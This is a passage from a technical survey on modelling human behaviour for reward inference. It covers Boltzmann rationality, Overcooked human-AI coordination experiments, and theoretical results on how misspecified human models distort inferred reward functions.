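where θ is the threshold at which a comparison starts to lose influence and k controls how sharply it does so. A choice that looks unbiased gets a β near 1, and one that looks biased gets a β near zero, which all but removes it from the training data. The judge assesses the answer the person chose and not just the question, so someone who avoids the trap in the Linda problem keeps full influence.

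Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger set, a language model trained with the varying β gave the unbiased answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before training and about 1.7 per cent after training with a fixed β. On the smaller set, the varying β reached 49.2 per cent, against 9 to 10 per cent for a fixed one, though that test had only 21 questions. Scores on a general test of truthfulness did not fall significantly.

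Fixed values of β from 0.1 to 1 all did about equally badly, as expected if a constant β only rescales the reward. When three labels in four favour the biased answer, the reward model will prefer the unbiased one only if that label's β is more than three times the β of each biased label. The judge has to supply that difference. For the 21 kinds of bias that it recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised at close to chance, the gain was at most one point. Much of the information about which answers are right therefore comes from the judge, and training directly on its verdicts would be a useful comparison. Horter and colleagues recognise a risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide which of people's stated preferences to discount. They respond that the method does so only for biases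 that psychologists have studied for decades. With real annotators, someone would still have to decide whether an unusual preference reflected a bias.

β could also depend on the situation. A driver may be reliable on motorways and hopeless at roundabouts. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant with a function β(s), so that the probability of a path is proportional to

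exp( Σ_s β(s) r(s) )

where the sum runs over the states on the path and r(s) is the reward in each. The extra flexibility makes the reward harder to recover. Only the product of β(s) and r(s) affects the path, so a driver who handles roundabouts badly looks the same as one who doesn't much mind what happens there. Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share one reward function but have different strengths. That suits a game with an announced score, but not the task of finding out what each person wants. The evidence so far is a small simulation in which the method recovered the values that had generated the data, since Lerner did not complete the planned experiments with human players. And although β(s) lets the model predict more wrong turns at roundabouts, each one is still a fresh random draw, so it cannot describe a driver who takes the same wrong exit every morning.

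## Predicting real players in the game Overcooked

A driver who habitually takes the wrong exit is making a *systematic* error, one that recurs whenever the situation does, but the Boltzmann formula allows only *independent* errors. Studying a task whose reward is already known, such as a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, helps show which kind people make. If a human model predicts badly there, the cause can't be a wrong guess about what the person wants.

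### Two chefs in five kitchens

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the simplified version of Overcooked. Two players each control a chef in a grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter, which earns both of them 20 points. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them, for instance by dropping an onion into a pot.

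There are five kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the chefs easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, one chef is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver the soup. Coordination Ring is a loop, so the chefs need to go around it in the same direction. Forced Coordination separates the chefs, so neither can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the best strategy is to pass onions over a counter instead of carrying them around it.

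Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of people online and recorded their games. They discarded games that were too short or that scored less than one person could have earned alone, which left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about three minutes long. They split these games in half and trained a model on each half by *behaviour cloning*, a form of supervised learning in which a neural network learns to predict a player's action from the current state, with no reward function. One model was a training partner for machines, and the other, the *proxy human*, stood in for a person in tests.

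The purpose was to test *self-play*, in which a machine learns by playing with copies of itself. Self-play had produced champions at competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake only helps the machine. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts the machine too. Carroll and colleagues give a small example of each kind of game. When the human errs, the machine gets a reward of 7 instead of the 3 it planned for in the competitive game, and 1 instead of 8 in the cooperative game.

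The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but with the proxy human they struggled to match a cloned model playing in their place. An agent trained with that cloned model did much better. Carroll and colleagues then paired each of 60 people with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a cloned human scored significantly more than the self-play agent (p = 0.01), though the advantage was smaller than in simulation. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two.

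That comparison leaves out 41 games, including many in which people mostly got in the machine's way, apparently to see how it would fail. When Carroll and colleagues included the uncooperative games, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). These games also show that people won't necessarily pursue the score they are told to pursue, even in an experiment designed around a known reward.

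The self-play agents had learned conventions that people don't share. In Coordination Ring, they usually relied on everyone going round in one direction, and kept colliding with people who went the other way. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) measured how badly such agents do with each other by training ten separately in each kitchen and scoring each one with itself and with the other nine. They then trained a second set, also by self-play, but started the training games from various positions that arise when separately trained agents play together.

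| Kitchen | Standard training, with itself | Standard training, with others | Varied starts, with itself | Varied starts, with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The varied starts recovered much of the lost score without any information about the partner. Gessler and colleagues conclude that self-play agents fail in Overcooked mostly because they meet unfamiliar positions. Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation for their own result, that a cloned human is simply an erratic partner who exposes the machine to more positions. They thought it unlikely, but it now looks more plausible. However, the partners in the table are all machines, and people are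 more varied. Separately trained agents do almost perfectly together in Cramped Room, yet Gessler and colleagues found that the agents released with the original game, even those trained with a cloned human, could stall there when a person left plates on several counters.

A team's score therefore depends on many things besides the human model. Checking whether the model predicts what people do next tests it more directly.

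### Choosing a policy instead of an action

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, ran that test, and they explain the problem with a commuter. The commuter can walk to work by three routes and wants the shortest, which is route B. For four days running, the commuter takes route A. Most people would expect route A again on the fifth day, but the Boltzmann model still predicts route B with high confidence. Once the reward is fixed, the model's prediction depends only on the current state:

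P(a_t | s₁, a₁, …, s_t) = P(a_t | s_t)

The four earlier walks make no difference. (Laidlaw and Dragan use the maximum causal entropy version of the model, but this holds for both versions.)

Their alternative applies the exponential to whole policies. The person draws a policy π once, with probability

p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

and then keeps to it. J(π) is the policy's expected return, so better policies are exponentially more likely. This is the *Boltzmann policy distribution*. An observer who sees some of the person's actions can update it by Bayes' rule:

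p(π | record) ∝ p(π) × π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

To predict the next action, the observer averages what the policies would do, weighting each by its updated probability.

Suppose there are two routes, a fast one worth 10 and a slow one worth 8, and two possible policies, taking the fast route nine days in ten or taking the slow route nine days in ten. Let β be 1 and, for simplicity, let J be the average value of a single trip. The policies are then worth 9.8 and 8.2, so the fast policy is initially about five times as likely. The observer gives the slow route a probability of 23 per cent on the first day. This rises to 62 per cent after one slow trip and 90 per cent after four. The ordinary Boltzmann model gives 12 per cent every day.

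In the full model, J includes the reward lost each time a habit recurs. A bad habit at a junction the commuter crosses daily is therefore much less likely than an equally bad one at a junction they rarely reach. The model also needs a starting weight for each policy before reward is considered, which Laidlaw and Dragan set with a parameter α. Most policies nearly always take the same action in a given state when α is low, but mix their actions when it is high. The new model replaces the assumption that errors are independent with an assumption about how consistent people are.

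There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network. The network takes the state and a vector z of 1,000 random numbers, and returns a probability for each action. Each z stands for one policy, which stays fixed for the whole game. Training has to make the policies good while keeping them varied, since otherwise every z would produce the same near-optimal play. Variety is hard to measure directly. A second network therefore learns to tell the generated policies from policies drawn using only the starting weights, and its score d(π) acts as a penalty on the first:

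maximise E[ βJ(π) − d(π) ]

One way to predict a player is to find which values of z fit the moves so far. An approximation of this method was slow and less accurate than a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained to predict the next action from all the earlier ones. The transformer's training data came from drawing 50,000 policies and simulating a game with each. This approach requires no human data, but it does require the reward function and a working simulation of the game.

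### How well the models predicted people

Laidlaw and Dragan used Carroll and colleagues' recordings from three of the kitchens: Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. At each step, a model assigned a probability to each of the six actions, and it scored better when it had given a higher probability to the action the player took.

Neither the Boltzmann-rational model nor a self-play agent did better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. Behaviour cloning, trained on other people's games in the same kitchen, did much better. The Boltzmann policy distribution came close to behaviour cloning, although it had data only from the earlier part of the same game, less than three minutes of play.

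The Boltzmann model fails partly because it is very bad at predicting when a player will do nothing. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", so a model can score well just by expecting people to stand still. When Laidlaw and Dragan kept the online updating but removed all information about reward, the predictions seemed to rival behaviour cloning, but they were poor once waiting was excluded. The Boltzmann model improved with waiting excluded, so it has some use for predicting which way a player will move, but it still trailed both behaviour cloning and the policy distribution. The value of β may also have hurt its predictions. Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10 because noisier simulated players earned almost nothing, rather than choosing the value that best fits real players.

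Repeated personal errors may be only part of the reason the Boltzmann model does badly. Laidlaw and Dragan show positions that recur within a game, where the player makes the same poor move each time. The policy distribution learns to predict the move, but the Boltzmann model does not. They also found that an α of 0.2, which describes consistent people, gave better predictions in all three kitchens than an α of 1. But behaviour cloning also predicts well, even though, like the Boltzmann model, it uses only the current state and ignores the player's earlier moves. It does so because it has learned from other players which mistakes are common. Some systematic errors are therefore shared by many people, while others are one person's habits, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. Giving a cloned model the player's earlier moves as well would help to separate them.

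The policy distribution also keeps the standard assumption that each player follows a single policy throughout the game. Carroll and colleagues saw people change their policies. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept to one path to the serving counter even when a person was standing in it, and people learned to stay out of the way. A model with a fixed z can infer a player's habits, but it does not account for a player who drops them.

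Laidlaw and Dragan also trained machines to cooperate with players drawn from each model, and tested them with a cloned proxy human rather than real people. In all three kitchens, machines trained with the policy distribution scored higher than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Their scores approached that of a machine trained with a cloned human, a method that needs human data.

A machine that could use its partner's earlier actions did about as well as one that saw only the current state. This is surprising, because the machine with memory should have adapted to the partner's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that machines with memory are harder to train. The test may also have left little to adapt to, because a model cloned from many players blends their habits and the games lasted only about a minute. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025)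 describes a test with real people that used four-minute games, partly to give adaptation within a game more time to show.

### Newer models of players

Recent work has mostly kept a hidden variable that links a player's actions over time, but papers disagree about what it represents. In Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes's *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026), it is a kind of running commentary in the player's head. A network generates new commentary at regular intervals from the player's recent moves, and a cloned policy acts on both the state and the commentary. The modelled player can therefore change approach during a game, which a fixed z doesn't allow. In Overcooked, this method scored higher with proxy humans than other forms of behaviour cloning did. It has no reward function, so it can imitate a player but doesn't estimate what the player wants.

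A player may also repeat an apparent mistake because they can't do anything else. Someone who always leaves the heavy lifting to a robot may be following a plan or may be unable to lift. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring what a partner can do when the goal is known. The method represents the partner's abilities as a list of yes-or-no entries, simulates how the team would play under each candidate list, and compares the result with the real game. In 225 Overcooked games from 15 people, human play often differed substantially from the single best plan for a given set of abilities, and comparing it with a varied set of plans gave much better estimates of those abilities. This supports replacing one optimal policy with a distribution over policies, though here the distribution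 helps to infer abilities rather than habits.

The newest test with real players used an agent trained without human data. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained the agent in many computer-generated kitchens, with machine partners taken from early, middle and late stages of their own training. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that training across many kitchens might make self-play more viable. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two kitchens where it had not trained, the agent scored significantly higher with 73 human players than five competing agents did.

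Part of the agent's training was to predict the next state of the game, which depends on what the partner does. It predicted people's movements better than chance, and more accurately in higher-scoring games. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that skilled players are easier to predict. Better predictions could also have caused the higher scores, since a team should score more when the agent anticipates its partner well.

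This result weakens the case that a machine needs a realistic human model to cooperate. But the agent was given the reward from the start (20 points for soup), whereas a machine in an assistance game would still need a human model to infer it.

### When the reward is unknown

Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known won't recover the right reward when it is unknown. They expect the policy distribution to do better, but leave testing this to future work. The policy distribution may also make the reward harder to infer, because it can explain as habit some behaviour that the Boltzmann model would attribute to preference.

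The two-route commuter example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the observer knows that one route is better by 2 and initially thinks either is equally likely to be the better one. The commuter then takes route A four times. In the Boltzmann model with β at 1, each trip multiplies the odds that the commuter prefers route A by 7.4, so they reach almost 3,000 to 1. With the two habits described earlier, the odds are only about 5 to 1, and more trips on route A cannot raise them further. After a few days the observer is sure of the habit, and seeing it again gives no new evidence of whether it is a good one. To learn more about what the commuter wants, the observer would have to watch them make different choices in different places.

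## How much a wrong human model distorts the inferred reward

Every human model described so far is wrong about people in some way, and better ones will be wrong too. A slightly wrong model could lead inverse reinforcement learning to a slightly wrong reward function or a badly wrong one. Skalse and Abate have proved in a series of papers that very small errors in a model can lead to a reward function that has little to do with the true one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that under certain conditions the error in the reward stays in proportion to the error in the model, and their experiments supported this. The two sets of results are compatible, and differ mostly because of how many reward functions the machine has to choose between.

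Skalse and Abate describe the problem with two human models. The person has a true reward function R* and acts by some rule g, so the machine observes the policy g(R*). The machine believes that people act by a rule f. With unlimited data, it settles on a reward function R_h that explains the behaviour under its own model:

f(R_h) = g(R*)

If the assumed model of human behaviour is wrong, the inferred reward R_h can differ from the true reward R*. Skalse and Abate prove that a misspecified model does no harm if and only if, whatever the person wants, they act as the model predicts for an equivalent reward function. Using the wrong rationality parameter β for a Boltzmann-rational person meets this condition, because it only rescales the inferred reward.

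### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper uses two standards for when reward functions are equivalent. Under the looser standard, they must have the same optimal policies. Under the stricter one, they must rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a machine can't find the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

| Model the machine assumes | When it learns the right optimal policies | When it learns the right ranking of all policies |
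|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Only if the model is exactly right | Never |
| Boltzmann-rational | If the person takes every action sometimes, and the best ones most often | Only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | If the person acts as the model would under some reward function with the same optimal policies | Only if the person fits the model, with any α |

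Suppose a driver chooses each day between three roads with rewards of 10, 8 and 6. The driver takes the best road 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random, so the best road gets 93.3 per cent of the trips and the others get 3.3 per cent each. An algorithm that models the driver as Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1 will infer that the best road's reward exceeds each of the others by log 28, or about 3.3. It identifies the best road correctly but assigns the other two equal rewards, so if the best road closes, it can't determine which of them to recommend.

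The looser standard allows noise of many shapes, but it doesn't cover habits. A commuter who takes the slow route most days breaks the condition, because their most frequent action isn't the best one. Maximum causal entropy can break it too. Suppose one turn leads to a single road worth 10, and another leads to a junction with three roads worth 9.5 each. With α at 1 and no discounting, a maximum-causal-entropy driver values the second turn at 9.5 + log 3, or about 10.6, and takes it on 65 per cent of trips. A machine that assumes the Boltzmann model will infer that the roads beyond that turn are better, although they are slightly worse.

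The optimality model treats every action a person takes as optimal, so any suboptimal action looks like evidence for a different set of optimal actions. Even when the model is correct, the person's actions reveal only which actions are optimal. That isn't enough to recover the full ranking of policies, because many different rankings share the same best policy.

Skalse and Abate also prove that if a machine with the correct model couldn't work out the reward from unlimited data, no incorrect model would guarantee that it could. This limits what a machine can gain by using a simple model for people whose real behaviour is ambiguous.

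### Why an error in β can still do harm

The theorem about β assumes unlimited data and a reward that the machine can freely rescale. Ghosal and colleagues found that assuming too high a β can make a machine perform much worse, but their machine had limited data and could not freely rescale the reward, so their finding does not contradict the theorem.

The theorem also requires a single β for everything the person does in the environment. Suppose a driver loses 2 by taking the wrong exit from a motorway and 3 by taking the wrong exit from a roundabout, but has a β of 1 on motorways and only 0.5 at roundabouts. With unlimited data, the log odds of a correct choice will be 2 on motorways and 1.5 at roundabouts. A machine that assumes a β of 1 everywhere will take these to be the losses and infer that motorway mistakes matter more. It still identifies the right exit in each place, so it meets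 the looser standard. But if it has to choose between a route guide that is reliable on motorways and one that is reliable at roundabouts, it will wrongly choose the motorway guide.

### A distance between reward functions

The 2023 results treat two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so they don't distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead uses a distance between reward functions.

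Subtracting one reward function from the other, entry by entry, and measuring the size of the difference doesn't work. Multiplying a reward function by a million moves it a long way without changing any preference. A reward function with very small values is close to its own negative, although the two have opposite preferences. The *STARC distance* (for standardised reward comparison) avoids both problems by putting each reward function into a standard form before comparing them:

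1. Collect every reward function that differs from R only by potential shaping or by redistribution across random outcomes, and take the smallest. Size here is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
2. Divide the result by its size, so that it has size 1. Call this s(R).
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two standard forms:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated reward functions, whose standard forms are at right angles to each other, are about 0.71 apart.

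For the driver with three roads, shaping can only add the same number to every road's reward, so the smallest version of a reward function is the one that averages zero. The true values of 10, 8 and 6 become 2, 0 and −2, and dividing by their Euclidean norm gives 0.71, 0 and −0.71. The same steps turn the inferred values, with two roads tied 3.3 below the best, into 0.82, −0.41 and −0.41. The STARC distance between the two results is 0.26, so the error is noticeable but the inferred reward is still a fair guide to the true one.

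The STARC distance also limits how much true reward a machine can lose when it switches policies because the inferred reward ranks the new one at least as high. The loss, as a share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. The worst-case loss has a matching lower bound, so a large distance always means that some such switch would lose a lot of true reward.

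### Small errors in the policy

Using this distance, Skalse and Abate proved that a model that predicts almost the right behaviour can still lead to a reward far from the true one. The inferred reward can be at a STARC distance of 1 from the true reward, however small the error in the predicted policy. This result covers every model in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models.

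If two routes are worth 10 and 9.98 and β is 1, a Boltzmann-rational driver takes the first on 50.5 per cent of trips. If the values are swapped, the driver takes it on 49.5 per cent. An error of one percentage point in the human model is therefore enough to mistake one driver for the other, even though their preferences are opposite. Estimating the driver's policy from too few trips could cause the same mistake.

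This result is less alarming than it sounds, because a driver who is nearly indifferent between two routes loses almost nothing by taking the wrong one. The STARC distance doesn't reflect how small that loss is, because it scales reward functions to the same size before comparing them. But if the driver's choices are nearly even because of carelessness, with a β far below 1, the true difference in reward between the routes could be large.

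Skalse and Abate proved that ruling out very small reward functions doesn't help, because a reward function can reach the minimum size through shaping, which adds to its size without affecting behaviour. In the Boltzmann case, it would help to require every candidate to have the same fixed size after removing shaping and redistribution. The Boltzmann model would then be a continuous one-to-one map on a closed and bounded set, so its inverse would be continuous too, and two candidates that are far apart would always produce policies that differ by at least some minimum amount. This requirement amounts to assuming in advance how much is at stake for the person, and the minimum difference between policies may be very small in a complicated environment.

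### Small errors in the discount factor and the environment

Skalse and Abate's results for the discount factor are harder to dismiss, because they don't depend on the person being nearly indifferent. If the machine assumes a discount factor even slightly different from the person's, no guarantee better than a STARC distance of 0.5 is possible. The theorem holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next, and for every model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, which includes all three standard models.

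The cause is that shaping cancels only at the discount factor for which someone designed it. Take shaping by a function Φ with discount factor γ₁, and rewrite it for another factor γ₂:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is ordinary shaping for γ₂, which does not change any preferences. The remainder, (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), is a real reward for reaching s′. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, this remainder can outweigh everything else in the reward function, even if γ₁ and γ₂ are almost equal.

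For example, a driver can go straight home or pass through a square on the way, and going straight home is better by 2. Now add a reward of 900 for driving into the square and a penalty of 1,000 for driving out of it one step later. If the driver discounts by 0.9, the penalty counts as 900 on the way in, so the two cancel and the driver's behaviour stays the same. If the driver discounts by 0.89, the penalty counts as 890, so the detour gains 10 and is now better than going straight home by 8.

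A record of the driver's trips therefore can't show whether these huge rewards exist, but they affect the result as soon as anyone evaluates the routes with a factor of 0.89. The same problem arises if the machine evaluates the routes with the driver's true factor, 0.9, but assumed 0.89 when it inferred the rewards. It will find many reward functions that fit the record equally well at 0.89 but give different results at 0.9. In both cases the failure comes from ambiguity that was already present when the model was right, and the mismatch makes that ambiguity affect the evaluation.

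Few people get a huge reward from entering a square and an almost exactly equal penalty from leaving it, and an algorithm biased towards simple reward functions would not infer that they do. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such reward functions could avoid the problem, provided the true one is not ruled out too. In the extreme case where only one step in the environment carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

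Even with simple rewards, a small error in the discount factor can cause a large distortion if the delays are long. Suppose a person with a factor of 0.99 chooses between 10 now and 30 in a hundred steps. The later reward is worth 11.0 today, so the person slightly prefers to wait. A machine that uses a factor of 0.98, and is given the correct value of the immediate reward, can fit these choices only by inferring that the later reward is about 83. If the choice is then between 25 now and the same later reward in fifty steps, the person would take the 25, because waiting is worth only 18 to them. A machine choosing on the person's behalf would wait, because it calculates that waiting is worth 30. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how steeply people discount vary fairly widely, so an error of this size is easy to make.

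Similarly, if the person and the machine use different transition functions, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible, even if the two functions differ only for one action in one state. Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a slippery grid, where someone who steps right moves right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each of these moves, and another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so someone who knows the grid is slippery will behave the same under either. On a grid where every step goes where the person intends, the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left.

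A system with an exact model of how people choose can still infer the wrong reward if it is wrong about how they think the world works. It can avoid this error by also learning their false beliefs. But learning the whole human model and the reward from the same behaviour isn't a general solution, because behaviour alone can't separate the two.

### Discounting that changes with the delay

These theorems assume that the person has *some* constant discount factor. Hyperbolic discounting instead gives a reward at delay t a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how impatient the person is. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* left open whether similar results hold for people who discount this way. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study the more basic question of what a machine could learn about such people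 with the right model.

Their example is a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 at the next step, and the benefits have a reward of 30 at the step after that. With k at 1, the discount weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 and the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and the person goes home. Constant discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

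The reversal makes it unclear what the best policy is, since the person wants to exercise at the start but not once they reach the gym. Skalse and Abate therefore define three new versions of the Boltzmann model for people who discount in other ways. They prove that a machine observing such a person can't in general learn enough about the reward to identify the optimal policy, even with unlimited data. So a more realistic model of discounting doesn't guarantee a more accurate inferred reward.

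### When the error stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues start from a different description of the reward. They assume that it depends on a list of parameters θ, which may be as short as a single number, and that no single reward or penalty exceeds some maximum size. The machine chooses the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under its model. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. For the error in the model they use the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the person's actions, of

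log( P_person(a | s) / P_model(a | s) )

It is zero if the model's probabilities exactly match the person's, and it grows as the model gives less probability to what the person does.

Hong and colleagues also begin with a negative result. When actions are continuous, a model can be arbitrarily close to the person's true behaviour in every state and for every θ, and the squared error in the inferred θ can still exceed half of its largest possible value. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring large numbers if θ is near 1 and small ones if it is near 0. The person is Boltzmann-rational, except that when θ is below 0.001, numbers in a tiny interval around one particular value become a billion times more likely. If that value is 1 and the only recorded choice is the number 1, a machine that doesn't know about the exception infers that θ is close to 1, when it is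 actually close to 0.

The interval has to be extremely narrow for the two models to count as close, so the person would hardly ever pick a number from it. The misleading record is therefore one that this person would almost never produce. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, and their main theorem is about the average record instead. It requires the models to be *strongly log-concave*. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Under that condition,

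average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the KL divergence averaged over the states that the person visits. The squared error is at most proportional to D, so to halve the bound on the error itself, one must cut D to a quarter.

With unlimited data, a short argument gives this bound. At the true θ, the machine's model explains the person's actions worse than the person's own probabilities do, and the shortfall is exactly D. No other θ can explain them better than the person's own probabilities, so the best-fitting θ improves on the true one by at most D. If the curve bends downwards by at least c everywhere, two points that differ in height by at most D can't be far apart when one of them is the peak. (The published proof takes a longer route and at one point averages over the wrong distribution. The shorter argument gives the same bound, and needs only the machine's model to be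 log-concave.)

The bound is weaker when c is smaller. For a person choosing between two routes, with β at 1 and θ as the difference in value, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better route. The curvature is about 0.10 when θ is 2 but only 0.0025 when θ is 6, because a person who almost never errs reveals little about the size of the difference. If the inference must allow for differences as large as 6, the bound is about forty times weaker than if the largest difference were 2.

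Log-concavity can also fail. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The probability of going up therefore falls and then rises again as θ increases, so one observed move can point to two separate ranges of θ.

They also work out how large D can get when the person uses the wrong transition function or a different discount factor. In both cases the upper limit is proportional to the size of the mistake, which is the opposite of what Skalse and Abate found. But the constants are very large. In a grid with five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula allows D to be as high as 500. For comparison, if a person always takes the same action and the model gives it a probability of 1 per cent, D is only 4.6. The formula shows that the error shrinks to zero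 as the mistake does, but it gives little indication of how large the error is for a realistic mistake, so evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

### Tests in grids and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues' first tests used three grids of 8 by 4 squares, each with a goal worth 3, a safer waypoint worth 1, and lava. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. The learning algorithm was given everything except the goal's value, which it had to infer within a range of 1 to 4.

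Some simulated people underestimated how often moves go astray, so they headed for the goal past the lava when the waypoint was the sensible choice. This makes the goal look more valuable than it is. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint too often. Hong and colleagues increased each bias gradually and calculated the errors in the inferred value exactly, without sampling any trips. In all three grids, the error grew with D, but less than proportionally. The same mistake about the environment caused a larger error in one grid than in the others, but D was also larger there, so D was a better guide to the error than the size of the mistake.

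Hong and colleagues then tested Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how much power they needed to move sideways and landed short of the pad. Others were programs whose training was stopped early to represent people who are still learning. The error again grew less than proportionally with D. These programs did not improve while their play was being recorded, so the test covers unskilled players but not players whose skill changes during the recording.

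To test real behaviour, Hong and colleagues had ten people play a version of the game with simpler controls. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one behaviour-cloning model on all the games and treated it as the true human. They then inferred the reward using a series of human models, each a mixture of the cloned player and a near-perfect one. As the share of the cloned player rose, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell steadily, and no small error in the human model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

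This shows that the bound isn't limited to biases that researchers invented, but the test is favourable because each mixture contains the right answer in a known proportion, so the models approach the truth in a straight line. Researchers who improve a human model in practice might correct one bias and leave another that the first had been offsetting. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of biased people caused large errors in the reward, and better models reduced them. These results support Hong and colleagues' view that better models help, but not that the errors are small to begin with.

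### How many reward functions the machine considers

Skalse and Abate allow any reward function that assigns a number to each step. That includes every shaped version of the true reward, and shaping doesn't affect the probability of anything the person does. The log-probability of the recorded behaviour therefore has zero curvature as the amount of shaping varies, so strong log-concavity can't hold. Hong and colleagues rule this out by assuming that only one θ fits the data best, because they treat ambiguity and misspecification as separate problems. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave unclear when log-concavity should hold.

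The cap on rewards also limits the distortion. In the square example, a penalty of 1,000 made the detour attractive. If no reward or penalty can exceed 10, a mistake of 0.01 in the discount factor can shift the detour's value by at most 0.1. That is far too little to overturn a preference of 2, though it could overturn a very weak one.

Skalse and Abate also require a guarantee that covers every possible true reward, so a single bad pair of reward functions rules a model out. They point out that a model could fail this test and still work for most of the rewards that people have. Hong and colleagues instead give a bound for the person's actual reward, averaging over the records that the person would produce. An average is more informative for a designer who expects ordinary users, but the worst case matters more to someone who needs assurance that a powerful machine won't pursue the wrong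 goal.

The choice of distance can make an error in the inferred reward look smaller or larger than it is. Hong and colleagues compare parameters because the machine may later act in an unknown environment, where even a small disagreement about rewards could have large effects. This is sensible for the position of a landing pad, since being wrong by a metre is better than being wrong by ten. In general, though, two close values of θ can lead to opposite actions, and Hong and colleagues suggest finding a better measure of similarity as future work. The STARC distance tracks which policies a reward function favours, but it gives a weak preference as much weight as a strong one.

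A roughly correct human model is probably accurate enough if the designer already knows what kind of thing the person wants and only has to find out where or how much. All of Hong and colleagues' experiments were of this kind and had one unknown parameter, whereas the model that researchers fitted to Google Maps trips had 360 million.

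## People who misunderstand how the environment works

In the standard model, a poor choice is a random slip. But people can also choose carefully and do badly because they are wrong about what their actions will do. Someone who brakes hard on an icy road is trying to stop, which would work on a dry road. An observer who sees this person skid winter after winter, and assumes they know that braking hard on ice causes skids, can only conclude that they want to skid.

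### A driver who distrusts the drawbridge

Suppose a driver can take a drawbridge or a ring road. The drawbridge gives a quick crossing nine times in ten and a queue otherwise. The driver values a quick crossing at 10, the ring road at 7 and a queue at 0, but wrongly believes that the bridge is stuck half the time. The driver therefore values the bridge at 0.5 × 10 = 5 and, with β = 1, takes the ring road on 88 per cent of trips. With correct beliefs, the driver would value the bridge at 9 and use it on 88 per cent of trips. A driver who seldom uses the bridge also has few chances to discover the mistake.

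An observer who knows the values of the ring road and the queue wants to work out x, the value of a quick crossing. The log odds in favour of the ring road are 2. If the observer assumes that the driver knows how reliable the bridge is, then

7 − 0.9x = 2

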